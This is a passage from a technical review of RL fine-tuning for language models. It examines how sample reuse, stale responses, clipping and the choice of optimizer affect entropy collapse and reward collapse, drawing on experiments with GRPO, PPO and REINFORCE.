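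Entropy might also have collapsed because 64 prompts offered too little variety for four steps. The last control quadrupled the batch to 256 prompts, so each of the four steps used as many prompts as a baseline step. Entropy still collapsed, perhaps faster. Each response was used in at most one update, so repeated sampling errors can't explain the collapse either. Unlike the baseline, this run makes four updates per batch and uses responses up to three updates old.

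### Four times the updates

He and colleagues plot entropy against the number of batches. After any given number of batches, a four-step run has made four times as many updates as the baseline, so it would lose entropy faster even if old responses did no harm. The right comparison is between batch 100 of the 256-prompt run and batch 400 of the baseline, when both have made 400 updates on the same number of responses and only the age of those responses differs.

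The report does not include this comparison, but its results allow a rough one. The baseline made 2,700 updates, as many as a four-step run makes in 675 batches. Its entropy declined gradually over those updates, while the four-step runs lost most of theirs within a few batches. Making four times as many updates per batch is not enough to explain that difference, so old responses probably contributed to the collapse. A plot of entropy against updates would test this better than this reading of the curves.

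He and colleagues did not match the runs on KL either, and with no penalty, nothing keeps two runs at a similar distance from the starting model. The collapsed runs' KL can still be split into a necessary part and a surplus, as before. Suppose a policy always writes the same 5,000-token answer, and the starting model gives that answer an average log probability of −0.2 per token. The KL is then 1,000 nats. If the starting model solved the problem only 1% of the time, removing all its wrong answers would have required a KL of just 4.6 nats. As entropy approaches zero, almost all of the KL is surplus. The collapsed policies are therefore far more concentrated than their reward requires, but it remains unknown whether a one-step run that reached the same KL would have kept more entropy.

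### More updates can also raise entropy

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch in GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using mini-batches and the usual clip range of 0.2. The entropy in the table is the average per token at the end of training, compared with about 0.37 before training. The other columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Mean accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
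|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

For a response of 1,000 tokens, these entropies add up to about 118, 23 and 18 nats. Mean accuracy rose only slightly, so greater accuracy on these problems can't explain the loss of entropy. The share of problems solved at least once fell, as one would expect if repeated attempts at the same problem had become more alike. But reward on the training problems rose with the number of updates, so part of the entropy loss may reflect better answers there. The runs were matched on clip range and training data but not on KL.

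When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy instead rose during training, and more updates per batch made it rise faster. Reuse seems to amplify the rise or fall in entropy already under way, and the clip helps determine which of the two occurs.

A token can reach the upper edge at 1.2 only if its probability can grow by 20%, so it must start below $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. The upper edge therefore limits gains for rare tokens, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Raising the edge gives rare tokens more room to grow. The lower edge instead protects rare tokens by limiting how far updates can push them down after a bad outcome. Loosening it from 0.8 to 0.72 gave a final entropy of 0.016, and tightening it to 0.88 gave 0.047. Removing both edges gave 0.067.

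No RLHF study found so far varies the number of PPO epochs and reports entropy. The nearest evidence comes from PPO on mathematics problems. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 of their own training runs, some rewarded using verified answers and others using the value model's predictions instead. They classed a run as collapsed if its entropy fell below 35% of its starting value and as diverged if it rose above 180%. Of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch, 23 collapsed or diverged, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. All 25 single-update runs on batches of 1,024 responses were stable, although a run could sharpen somewhat and still count as stable. In the main PPO run, entropy still fell from 0.32 to 0.25 over 300 batches.

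These results come from past runs, not a controlled sweep. The runs also differed in starting model, response limit, reward and clip range, and the stable group of 25 used the final, improved reward. Differences in starting model or clip range probably don't explain the failures on their own, because multi-update runs failed with three different starting models, and all eight that used the symmetric clip of 0.2 failed. Clip range may still account for some of the divergence, since most of the early multi-update runs had an upper clip edge of 1.28, the setting at which Jin and colleagues found that extra updates raised entropy.

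### When stale responses make the reward collapse

In asynchronous training, responses go stale because the machines that generate them use a copy of the policy that is synced only every $S$ updates. Taking several mini-batch steps on each batch has the same effect on a smaller scale, with $S$ equal to the number of steps per batch.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ together. They trained Meta's small models Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using AdamW and a learning rate that stayed constant within each run. By "collapse" they mean an abrupt, severe fall in mean reward. Each cell gives the update at which the reward collapsed. The two models gave identical results.

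| Updates between refreshes, $S$ | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed, so the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/S$. The grid is too coarse to determine the exponent. In further runs with the 3B model, the limit was between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ at $S=8$ and between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ at $S=32$. A fourfold increase in $S$ thus lowers the limit by a factor between 2 and 6.25.

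Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate and not on $S$. The cumulative learning rate at collapse (the update number multiplied by the learning rate) was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in every case. The exact agreement is partly due to rounding, because Song and colleagues record a collapse at the refresh where the failed policy first generates responses. At $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $S=8$, the policy failed between updates 25 and 32. At $S=32$, it could have failed at any point up to update 32. Qwen3-8B, tested only at $S=16$, also collapsed at a fixed cumulative learning rate, which was twice as large.

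### How old responses could reinforce recent movement

A gradient computed from old responses differs from the one that fresh responses would give. Song and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the size of this error is at most proportional to the distance between the current parameters and those that generated the responses. Under Adam, this bound is proportional to $k\eta$ after $k$ updates without new responses, and it returns to zero each time new responses are generated.

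The bound doesn't give the direction of the error. To explain the collapse, Song and colleagues assume that the error points along the policy's recent movement, so old responses push the policy further in that direction. The strength of this push relative to the gradient noise depends on $\eta$ times the mean age of the responses, $(S-1)/2$. When this product exceeds a threshold, the movement sustains itself from one refresh to the next instead of being broken up by noise. This threshold gives the $1/S$ rule for all but small $S$.

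Adam's step length explains the timing. When the gradient keeps its direction, each step has nearly its full length, so the distance the parameters move is proportional to the sum of the learning rates. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward drops when the policy leaves the region around its starting point where the GRPO objective is reliable. A larger $S$ makes this drift possible, but can't make it faster once the steps have reached full length.

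The proof does not show which direction the feedback takes or that it persists across refreshes, and the measurements only partly support these claims. Successive gradients pointed in more similar directions for much of the fast-collapsing runs. In all three seeds of the run with $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, however, the similarity first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only near the collapse. That run improved for most of its 320 updates, so a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it.

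The two laws concern reward, and Song and colleagues did not test whether they hold for diversity. A policy that always gives the same correct answer earns full reward and would count as stable. The Skywork runs suggest that entropy can collapse at a smaller product of learning rate and mean response age than reward does. That product was at least $1.5\times10^{-6}$ in every Llama run that collapsed. It was also $1.5\times10^{-6}$ in the four-step Skywork runs, but only $0.5\times10^{-6}$ in the two-step runs, which lost their entropy too. The comparison is loose because the constants depend on the model and the training setup.

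*GAC* (2026) also found that GRPO's training reward degraded as responses aged and collapsed at 32 updates. Age alone does not always cause this. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method without importance ratios, whose accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% across refresh intervals from 8 to 128 updates. This experiment also measured accuracy rather than diversity.

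### What importance ratios and clipping correct

The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO, also called an importance ratio, corrects for stale responses only in part. For a single choice with advantages $A$, it corrects the average exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

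However, the ratio for token $t$ corrects only for the probability of that token given the text before it, and that text still comes from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response. If each of 10,000 tokens had become just 0.1% more likely, the product would be about 22,000, and a few responses would dominate the batch. Developers accept the partial correction because the full one is so noisy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes several newer methods that compromise between the two. For example, GSPO clips a ratio for the whole response after adjusting for its length, while M2PO ignores the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

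The ratios also don't update the advantages, which compare a response's reward with the old policy's expected reward. They can't make up for responses missing from the batch either. If a batch contains only two of a hundred possible correct derivations, a second pass raises the probability of those two again, however accurate the ratios are.

Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, make part of this precise. They consider a new policy $\pi_\theta$ that trains on data from the latest policy $\pi_k$ and its predecessors, $\omega$ policies in all. Their lower bound on the improvement over $\pi_k$ has the form

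$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \text{reweighted advantage}-\frac{c_1}{\omega}\sum_{i=0}^{\omega-1}D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k-i})-\frac{c_2}{\omega}\sum_{i=0}^{\omega-1}D_{\max}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-i}).$$

Here $J$ is expected reward without a KL penalty, $D$ is the average difference between two policies' probabilities over the situations in the data, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest such difference in any situation. The last term comes from using old advantages. It doesn't contain $\theta$, so no update can reduce it, and it stays small only if successive policies stay close together. With a single batch ($\omega=1$) it is zero. Both constants become infinite when later rewards aren't discounted, which is the usual setting for language models, so there the bound shows which quantities matter but doesn't give a usable number.

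PPO replaces the penalty on moving away from the old policy with clipping, which takes effect only after a probability ratio has left the clipping range. A single large step can therefore still move the ratio far outside that range. With one update per batch, clipping never takes effect, so it can't explain the stability of the single-update PPO runs.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) shows that PPO's clip can also let a policy converge to a mediocre action. In the experiment, the policy chooses among 100 actions. Half give no reward, one gives an average reward of 1, and the others give about 0.5. If a batch misses the best action, PPO raises the probabilities of the mediocre ones by as much as the clip allows, which makes the best one rarer in the next batch. PPO converged to a mediocre action in about half of the runs, and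 still did so in 15% of runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the clip with a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, all 20 runs found the best action.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues left open whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse. In this small problem, clipping alone did not prevent it, but their proposed remedy, a penalty that pulls towards the latest policy, did.

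### PPO epochs in games and simulated robots

Outside language models, researchers have compared many more passes per batch. Montenegro and colleagues controlled for the number of updates, which the Skywork experiments did not. They started with tuned PPO settings for simulated robots. In one arm, they quadrupled the number of passes over each batch. In the other, they kept the last four batches and drew every mini-batch evenly from all of them. Both arms make four times as many updates as standard PPO, and both let a sample be used in the same number of updates. The table gives mean final reward over ten runs, where higher is better.

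| Task | Standard PPO | Four times the passes | Last four batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.35 | −6.76 | −4.25 |
| Walker2d | 2,430 | 682 | 3,740 |
| Hopper | 2,530 | 1,190 | 3,220 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,330 | 4,840 | 5,960 |

Repeating one batch hurt badly on three of the four tasks, whereas the same number of updates on a mixture of older batches helped on every task, so the number of updates doesn't explain the failures. One possible reason is that, as in the two-response model, the errors of a single batch add up over repeated passes, while those of four batches partly cancel. This doesn't explain the Skywork run with 256 prompts, which collapsed without repeating a response. Mixing also did worse than standard PPO on Hopper when it used the last eight batches and eight times the updates, scoring 2,130. Montenegro and colleagues compared rewards, not entropy, and their standard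 setting for Hopper already makes 320 updates per batch, compared with the one to four common for language models.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO on six Atari games and on simulated robots, varying the number of passes per batch while keeping the learning rate constant. They periodically measured the feature rank, the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. A low rank means that the network represents different situations in nearly the same way. The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot configurations, and it declined sooner with more passes. In some cases the rank and the policy's performance collapsed together. Fewer passes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it when training ran long enough.

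The collapsed policies had high entropy. Most neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the output depended only on constant terms and the policy chose almost at random in every situation. Heavy reuse can therefore ruin a policy while its entropy rises, and an entropy curve alone wouldn't distinguish this from healthy exploration. Measuring how much the policy's choices vary between inputs would, because Moalla and colleagues found that this variation had dropped to zero.

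They also explain why the clip fails to stop the collapse. Suppose the last hidden layer has shrunk to one working neuron, and the same action has a positive advantage in situations $x$ and $y$. Once the action's ratio in $x$ reaches the edge of the band, the clip removes the gradient from $x$. But the gradient from $y$ still changes the same few weights, which keeps raising the action's probability in $x$ if the neuron has the same sign in both situations. With a high-rank representation, the two gradients would hardly interfere. As the rank falls, they align, the ratios leave the band, and the larger changes damage the representation further. A penalty on changes in the hidden layer's activations kept the rank higher and prevented the worst failures in two of the games.

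These experiments use small networks without normalization layers, and none is a transformer, so the collapse may not occur in language models. A natural way to check would be to measure feature rank alongside entropy in the PPO runs recorded by Li, Li and colleagues in which entropy diverged.

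## Experiments that swap the optimizer

A higher learning rate and extra passes over a batch both move the policy further on the same responses. SGD takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks, but AdamW doesn't necessarily, so a policy trained with AdamW could keep moving even when it has little left to learn.

### The hypothesis

Late in training most prompts already earn full reward, so most advantages are close to zero. The gradient that remains is small and largely sampling noise. Suppose one parameter's gradient is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every update. After $n$ updates, SGD has typically moved the parameter by $\eta\sigma\sqrt n$. Adam divides by its estimate of the gradient's size, which is about $\sigma$, so the typical movement is $\eta\sqrt n$ however small $\sigma$ is. (With the usual $b_1=0.9$, a single step is only about $0.23\eta$ long, because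 averaging cancels much of the noise. Neighbouring steps overlap, though, and add up to the same total.)

In the two-response model, each parameter's gradient has standard deviation $|r-b|\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Dividing the learning rate by this and putting the result into the formula for the spread $V$ gives

$$V_{\text{SGD}}\approx\frac{\alpha(r-b)^2}{\beta m},\qquad V_{\text{Adam}}\approx\frac{\alpha\,|r-b|}{\beta\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

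The learning rates for SGD and Adam can be set so that both give the same spread when the reward is 1 above the baseline. If a better baseline then cuts that gap to 0.1, the spread falls a hundredfold under SGD but only tenfold under Adam. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that Adam leaves more drift, which should appear as excess sharpening at equal KL because drift does not increase reward.

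Adam adjusts slowly to changes in gradient size, however. With the usual $b_2=0.999$, its average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 updates, and many language model runs are shorter than that. If gradients shrink tenfold halfway through a run of 300 updates, Adam's steps at the end are about seven times smaller than before the drop. In short runs, Adam therefore behaves more like SGD than its update formula implies.

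The slow average causes a different problem when gradients grow. After a long period of small gradients, a sudden run of large ones in one direction can make Adam's steps about 6.6 times the learning rate, because the average of gradients adjusts much sooner than the average of squares. Setting $b_1=b_2$ prevents this, since the square of an average can never exceed the average of the squares under the same weights. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) cites earlier research that attributed policy collapse to such jumps, and tested PPO with both constants at 0.99. The agent learned faster than any other in the project but still collapsed quickly. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) instead changes how Adam counts its updates.

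The other half of the hypothesis concerns momentum. With $b_1=0.9$, nearly half of Adam's average comes from gradients at least seven updates old, which earlier versions of the policy produced. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) points out that PPO solves a fixed problem within each batch but a different one in the next. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) makes a similar point about learning value functions, where each iteration has its own loss but Adam keeps its old averages. Resetting the averages prevents this carry-over but also discards whatever the batches had in common.

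When gradient errors are pure noise, though, momentum only delays their effect on the policy. The weights it puts on each gradient sum to 1 over time, so each batch's error still moves the policy by one step's worth, whereas an extra pass over the batch moves it again. Momentum could sharpen a policy only where old gradients consistently point the wrong way.

### Measurements inside Adam

In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW's internal averages during GRPO and supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They recorded the averages for 430 million parameters at step 50. The square root of the averaged squared gradient, which Adam divides by, had a standard deviation across parameters of $2.3\times10^{-7}$ in GRPO and $5.1\times10^{-6}$ in fine-tuning, about 22 times as much. They infer that per-parameter scaling matters less in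 reinforcement learning, since a divisor that barely varies across parameters could be replaced by adjusting the global learning rate.

That inference is weak, because a standard deviation shrinks along with the gradients even if the proportions between parameters stay the same. A GRPO run on coding tasks gives a better idea of the proportions. The effective learning rate (the nominal rate divided by Adam's divisor) ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most parameters between 1 and 10, so Adam still treats parameters very differently. The small constant $c$ in the divisor limits the upper end of that range. With a nominal rate of $10^{-6}$ and $c=10^{-8}$, the effective rate can't exceed $10^{-6}/10^{-8}=100$, and a parameter whose gradients fall far below $10^{-8}$ gets steps that shrink with its gradients, as under SGD.

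Mukherjee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between momentum's accumulated average of past gradients and the next gradient, and found 0.997 in fine-tuning and −0.007 in GRPO. They attribute the near-zero value to the changing policy, which they say makes old gradients irrelevant. Enough noise would also produce a value near zero. Even if the policy never changed, the expected cosine would be below 0.01 if the true gradient had 0.2% of the noise's squared length. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, found that GRPO gradients do have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than fine-tuning gradients on the same model.

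The lengths of Adam's steps support the same conclusion. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on household tasks in a text-based simulator and measured how far AdamW moved the weights at each update. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the root-mean-square step in the hidden weight matrices averaged $2.0\times10^{-7}$ over the run, or 0.20 times the learning rate. A steady gradient would give steps close to the full learning rate, and pure noise would give steps of 0.23 times the learning rate, assuming the usual $b_1=0.9$. Most of Adam's movement in these runs therefore looks like noise, as the hypothesis requires. The step lengths don't show whether that movement makes the policy's outputs less varied.

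### SGD against AdamW in language models

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained with four optimizers: AdamW, SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 to train Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for about 270 updates on 35,000 mathematics problems. The table gives mean accuracy over six benchmarks, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. A parameter counts as changed if it ended more than $10^{-5}$ from its starting value.

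| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5 | 58.2 | 27.6 | 8.7% |
| SGD | 70.0 | 56.8 | 29.6 | 0.01% |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 | 0.01% |
| RMSProp | 71.1 | 59.0 | 28.4 | 13.5% |

SGD kept up with AdamW, which is surprising given SGD's poor record in supervised training of transformers. Most of the differences are too small to rank the optimizers. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more of these problems raises the mean score by about half a point. The only large gap came with a 3,000-token limit, when Qwen3-8B scored 47.1 with SGD with momentum and 55.6 with AdamW. Nearly all of that gap comes from 15 of the 60 problems in the two small benchmarks. Results with PPO were similar. In a longer run of 500 updates, on tasks that got harder as the model improved, SGD scored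 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than AdamW.

AdamW changed hundreds of times as many parameters for no extra reward, but this is weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears, because the counts are a limited measure of how the policy changed. The number of parameters that pass the threshold depends on step size and rounding as well as on learning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a random walk of 270 steps covers about $1.6\times10^{-5}$, just past the threshold, and rounding in the low-precision weights hides many of the smaller changes.

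An update that changes few parameters can also change the policy a lot. For example, a model might have one sensitive parameter and 99 others whose gradient noise is 100 times smaller, so that their entries in the Fisher matrix are 10,000 times smaller. SGD moves almost only the sensitive parameter, while Adam moves all 100 by the same amount. If the two updates have the same total length, the KL of the SGD step is nearly 100 times that of the Adam step. Sparse updates are therefore not evidence that SGD stays closer to the reference model.

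Mukherjee and colleagues report no entropy, KL or diversity results in the paper or its appendices. Their KL coefficient was also below the range in which Li and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved the odds between equally good answers. In Li and colleagues' toy setting, the policy also collapsed with SGD, but more slowly.

### What the coding results can show

The closest thing to a diversity measure is a pair of coding benchmark scores. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts. If both scores come from the same ten attempts, pass@1 divided by pass@10 is the average success rate on the problems the model solved at least once. These are the scores for Qwen3-1.7B with a 4,000-token limit.

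| Benchmark | AdamW, pass@1 / pass@10 | Ratio | SGD, pass@1 / pass@10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 44.0 / 54.9 | 80% | 49.3 / 56.1 | 88% |
| HumanEval+ | 37.0 / 47.0 | 79% | 44.1 / 50.6 | 87% |
| MBPP | 39.3 / 64.4 | 61% | 49.6 / 65.2 | 76% |
| MBPP+ | 46.8 / 72.2 | 65% | 59.0 / 73.0 | 81% |

On each benchmark, the SGD model solved slightly more problems and solved them much more reliably. On HumanEval, the pass@10 difference is two problems out of 164.

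A smaller gap between the two scores could come from better learning or from more uniform samples. For example, if a policy writes only two programs for a problem, one right and one wrong, and picks the right one 80% of the time, training could raise that to 88% by improving its programming. Sharpening the policy by raising its 4-to-1 odds to the power 1.44 would also give 88%, without any learning. Where the more likely program is wrong, the same sharpening lowers pass@1. The SGD policy could therefore have produced this table by being better at programming or, contrary to the hypothesis, by being the sharper of the two.

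In the entropy decomposition used for the learning-rate sweeps, the scores also depend on $\rho$, the probability of a correct response, but not on $H^+$, the variety among correct responses, which matters most here. Ten copies of one working program earn the same pass@1 and pass@10 as ten different working programs. Mukherjee and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.2, which raises every token's probability to the fifth power before rescaling. This turns a preference of 2 to 1 into 32 to 1, so the test samples came from a far narrower distribution than the one training produced.

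A fall in pass@k would need careful interpretation. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that GRPO can lower pass@k relative to the untrained model while raising single-attempt accuracy. A policy can also lose much of the entropy among its wrong answers without changing pass@k.

### Small problems with known rewards

In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) compared SGD and Adam on a simulated auction. The agent bids five times per episode against a rival who always bids 5. Bids below 5 lose and earn nothing, so an update that pushes most bids below 5 also removes the samples the agent needs to recover. They trained tiny networks for 1,000 rounds, using three learning rates per optimizer and three seeds per learning rate. They counted a run as successful if its average reward over the last 100 rounds was at least 5 out of a possible 25.

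With REINFORCE, 7 of 9 Adam runs and 6 of 9 SGD runs succeeded, both with and without a baseline. The SGD failures all came at the highest learning rate, $10^{-4}$, and none at $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-5}$. With an actor-critic method, which learns a value model as PPO does, 3 of 9 runs succeeded with each optimizer. These counts depend on the learning rates Kumar and colleagues tried, and they caution that the Adam and SGD grids don't represent equal update sizes.

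They also rescaled every SGD step to a nearly constant length, which tests the hypothesis more directly because it removes the property that supposedly protects SGD. All 18 REINFORCE runs with this change succeeded, whereas all 18 controls with an ordinary fixed learning rate failed, though the controls ran for half as long. In this task the damage came from large gradients, and normalization shortens the steps they produce. The hypothesis covers only normalization's other effect, which is to amplify weak gradients.

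However, their collapse is a drop in reward, and entropy may not fall with it. The policy draws bids from a normal distribution, whose entropy depends only on its standard deviation, so the average bid can fall from 10 to 3 without reducing entropy.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) presents a solvable model of concentration. A policy answers many two-choice problems and earns reward for agreeing with its own majority vote, with no outside check on whether the majority is right. Each problem has its own parameter, and all problems share another, which represents anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a bias towards one output token. Training makes the policy more likely to give the answer it already favours on each problem. Any small imbalance in the shared parameter also grows, and if there are enough problems, it pulls them all to the same answer.

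With $N$ problems, SGD gives each problem's own parameter only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. A problem's own parameter gets a gradient only when that problem is in the batch, and Adam makes these rare steps larger because it divides by an average that includes many zero gradients. Adam also makes the shared parameter's growth rate proportional to its coupling strength $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=0.2$, the policy collapsed to a single answer once there were about 100 problems under SGD and about 900 under Adam.

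So Adam made collapse across problems harder, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The factor of nine depends on Ding's hyperparameters, and the self-assigned reward differs from RLHF, where the reward model stays fixed. The model also doesn't show that Adam preserves per-input diversity. Adam delays the shared collapse because the policy settles on a separate answer for each problem sooner, so it can still end up certain on every problem.

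### Muon

Muon discards more information about gradient size than Adam does. It takes the averaged gradient of each weight matrix and sets all its singular values, which measure the strengths of its separate directions, to about the same value. The weights then move about as far along a direction that is mostly noise as along one with a clear signal. If equalizing step sizes sharpens policies, Muon should sharpen them more than Adam does.

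The evidence on reward is mixed. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, accuracy rose steadily under AdamW and fell to nearly zero under Muon. They attribute the fall to the amplified noise, and their own variant, which suppresses the weak directions, did better than both. Accuracy near zero could mean that the policy repeats one wrong answer or that it writes gibberish, and the accuracy curves don't show which.

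Ruan and colleagues got the opposite result on the household tasks. They used GRPO and two related methods that assign credit to individual steps of a task. With one of the related methods, a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed 38% of tasks late in training using AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and 66% using Muon at $3\times10^{-5}$. Muon's updates were about 3.5 times as long as AdamW's. When Ruan and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to 0.8 times the length of AdamW's, the success rate dropped to 26%. This suggests that much of Muon's advantage came from longer updates, although the rescaling also changed how movement was divided between layers.

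Longer steps did not work as well with AdamW. At three times its usual learning rate, success late in training in that setting varied between 3% and 63% across runs, and at ten times the rate it was zero. Under GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 for both optimizers, Muon also moved the policy further from the reference model than AdamW did. Ruan and colleagues plot entropy against training steps, but the curves can't isolate the effect of the optimizer because KL and success rates also differed between the runs.

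### Matching learning rates

The same learning rate has different effects under different optimizers. Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.1 for SGD and $10^{-6}$ for AdamW. The effect differs even between SGD with and without momentum, because their version of momentum adds each new gradient to a running sum without scaling it down. With a momentum constant of 0.9, each gradient eventually counts ten times, so a rate of 0.01 with momentum behaves roughly like 0.1 without it.

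One can instead tune each optimizer for reward. Mukherjee and colleagues tried SGD at five learning rates on Qwen3-8B and found that 0.1 and 1 both worked, 0.01 learned too slowly and 10 crashed. They also searched over rates for RMSProp and for SGD with momentum, but kept AdamW at $10^{-6}$ throughout, so AdamW might have done better at another rate. Tuning for reward is a sensible way to choose an optimizer, but it doesn't show whether the best runs moved the policy equally far from the reference model. It also takes a lot of compute, since according to Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, no adaptive step-size method both avoids tuning and reaches the best policy quickly.

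Matching step lengths, as Ruan and colleagues did, makes the movement in parameters comparable but not the movement of the policy, as the example with 100 parameters shows. It is also unsafe to predict one optimizer's steps from the other's. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested three methods that use a model of the optimizer's step to keep training stable. The policy was trained with Adam, and two of the three methods failed to prevent collapse when they modelled Adam's steps as SGD steps.

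Testing the claim about equal measured KL requires comparing runs matched on KL from the reference model. The design described for learning rates can be reused, with a separate range of learning rates and KL coefficients for each optimizer. The code must otherwise be identical, because *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that small implementation details can make entropy collapse in algorithms that should preserve it.

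No comparison of AdamW with SGD or Muon found so far reports entropy at matched KL. *ReCo* (2026) has the closest design, but it changes how GRPO weights the advantages, not the optimizer. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, final entropy was 0.164 with the new weights and 0.041 with ordinary GRPO, at KL values of a similar scale. If the Adam hypothesis is right, SGD should likewise produce higher entropy than AdamW at similar KL.

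## Comparisons of PPO with REINFORCE-style training

In the experiments on learning rates, sample reuse and optimizers, researchers changed one setting and tried to keep the rest fixed. Many developers instead replace PPO with REINFORCE or RLOO, which changes several settings at once, so a difference in diversity between a PPO run and a REINFORCE run can have several causes. The table lists the usual settings for each method.

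| Setting | PPO | REINFORCE and RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | Several | Usually one |
| Correction for old samples | Clipped probability ratio | None |
| Baseline | A value model, trained alongside the policy | Average of past rewards, or mean reward of the other responses to the prompt |
| What earns the reward | Each token | The whole response |
| KL penalty | Charged token by token | Charged once per response |
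| Scale of the advantages | Usually normalized | Often left alone |
| Models in memory | Four | Three |

### Learned baselines and loose names

PPO's value model does more than reduce noise. Let $V(s_t)$ be its prediction of the reward still to come before token $t$, and $R_t$ the reward at that token, which is only a KL penalty until the last token brings the reward model's score. PPO computes

$$\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\sum_{i\ge0}w^i\,\delta_{t+i},$$

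with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 (usually written $\lambda$, which stands for the strength of the reward tilt in the earlier sections). At $w=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel. The advantage is then the actual reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$, which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. At the common setting of 0.95, the reward model's score enters the first token's advantage in a 50-token response with a weight of $0.95^{49}$, or 0.08. Predictions supply the rest, and their errors bias the gradient. RLOO's baseline can't do that.

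The names "PPO" and "REINFORCE" don't determine these settings. Lambert notes that one can combine RLOO's advantage estimates with PPO's clipping, and *CPGD* (2025) describes REINFORCE++ as REINFORCE with several of PPO's optimizations added.

Two implementations of PPO with Adam can also behave differently. In an earlier reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues fed the same saved responses and rewards to the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of Adam. After two passes, the approximate KL between the new and old policies was 0.00037 with TensorFlow and 0.0024 with PyTorch, and the largest probability ratio was 1.23 with TensorFlow and 1.81 with PyTorch. The two libraries put the small constant $c$ in different places in Adam's formula, which makes it effectively about 32 times smaller in PyTorch at the first update when $b_2=0.999$. With the larger GPT-2 XL, the KL from the reference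 model reached 17.5 in one PyTorch run.

### Back to Basics

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that language models don't need most of PPO's machinery. They trained Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues only. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts against reference responses, and the table gives the percentage of the model's responses that GPT-4 preferred. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $w=1$ and no clipping or ratio.

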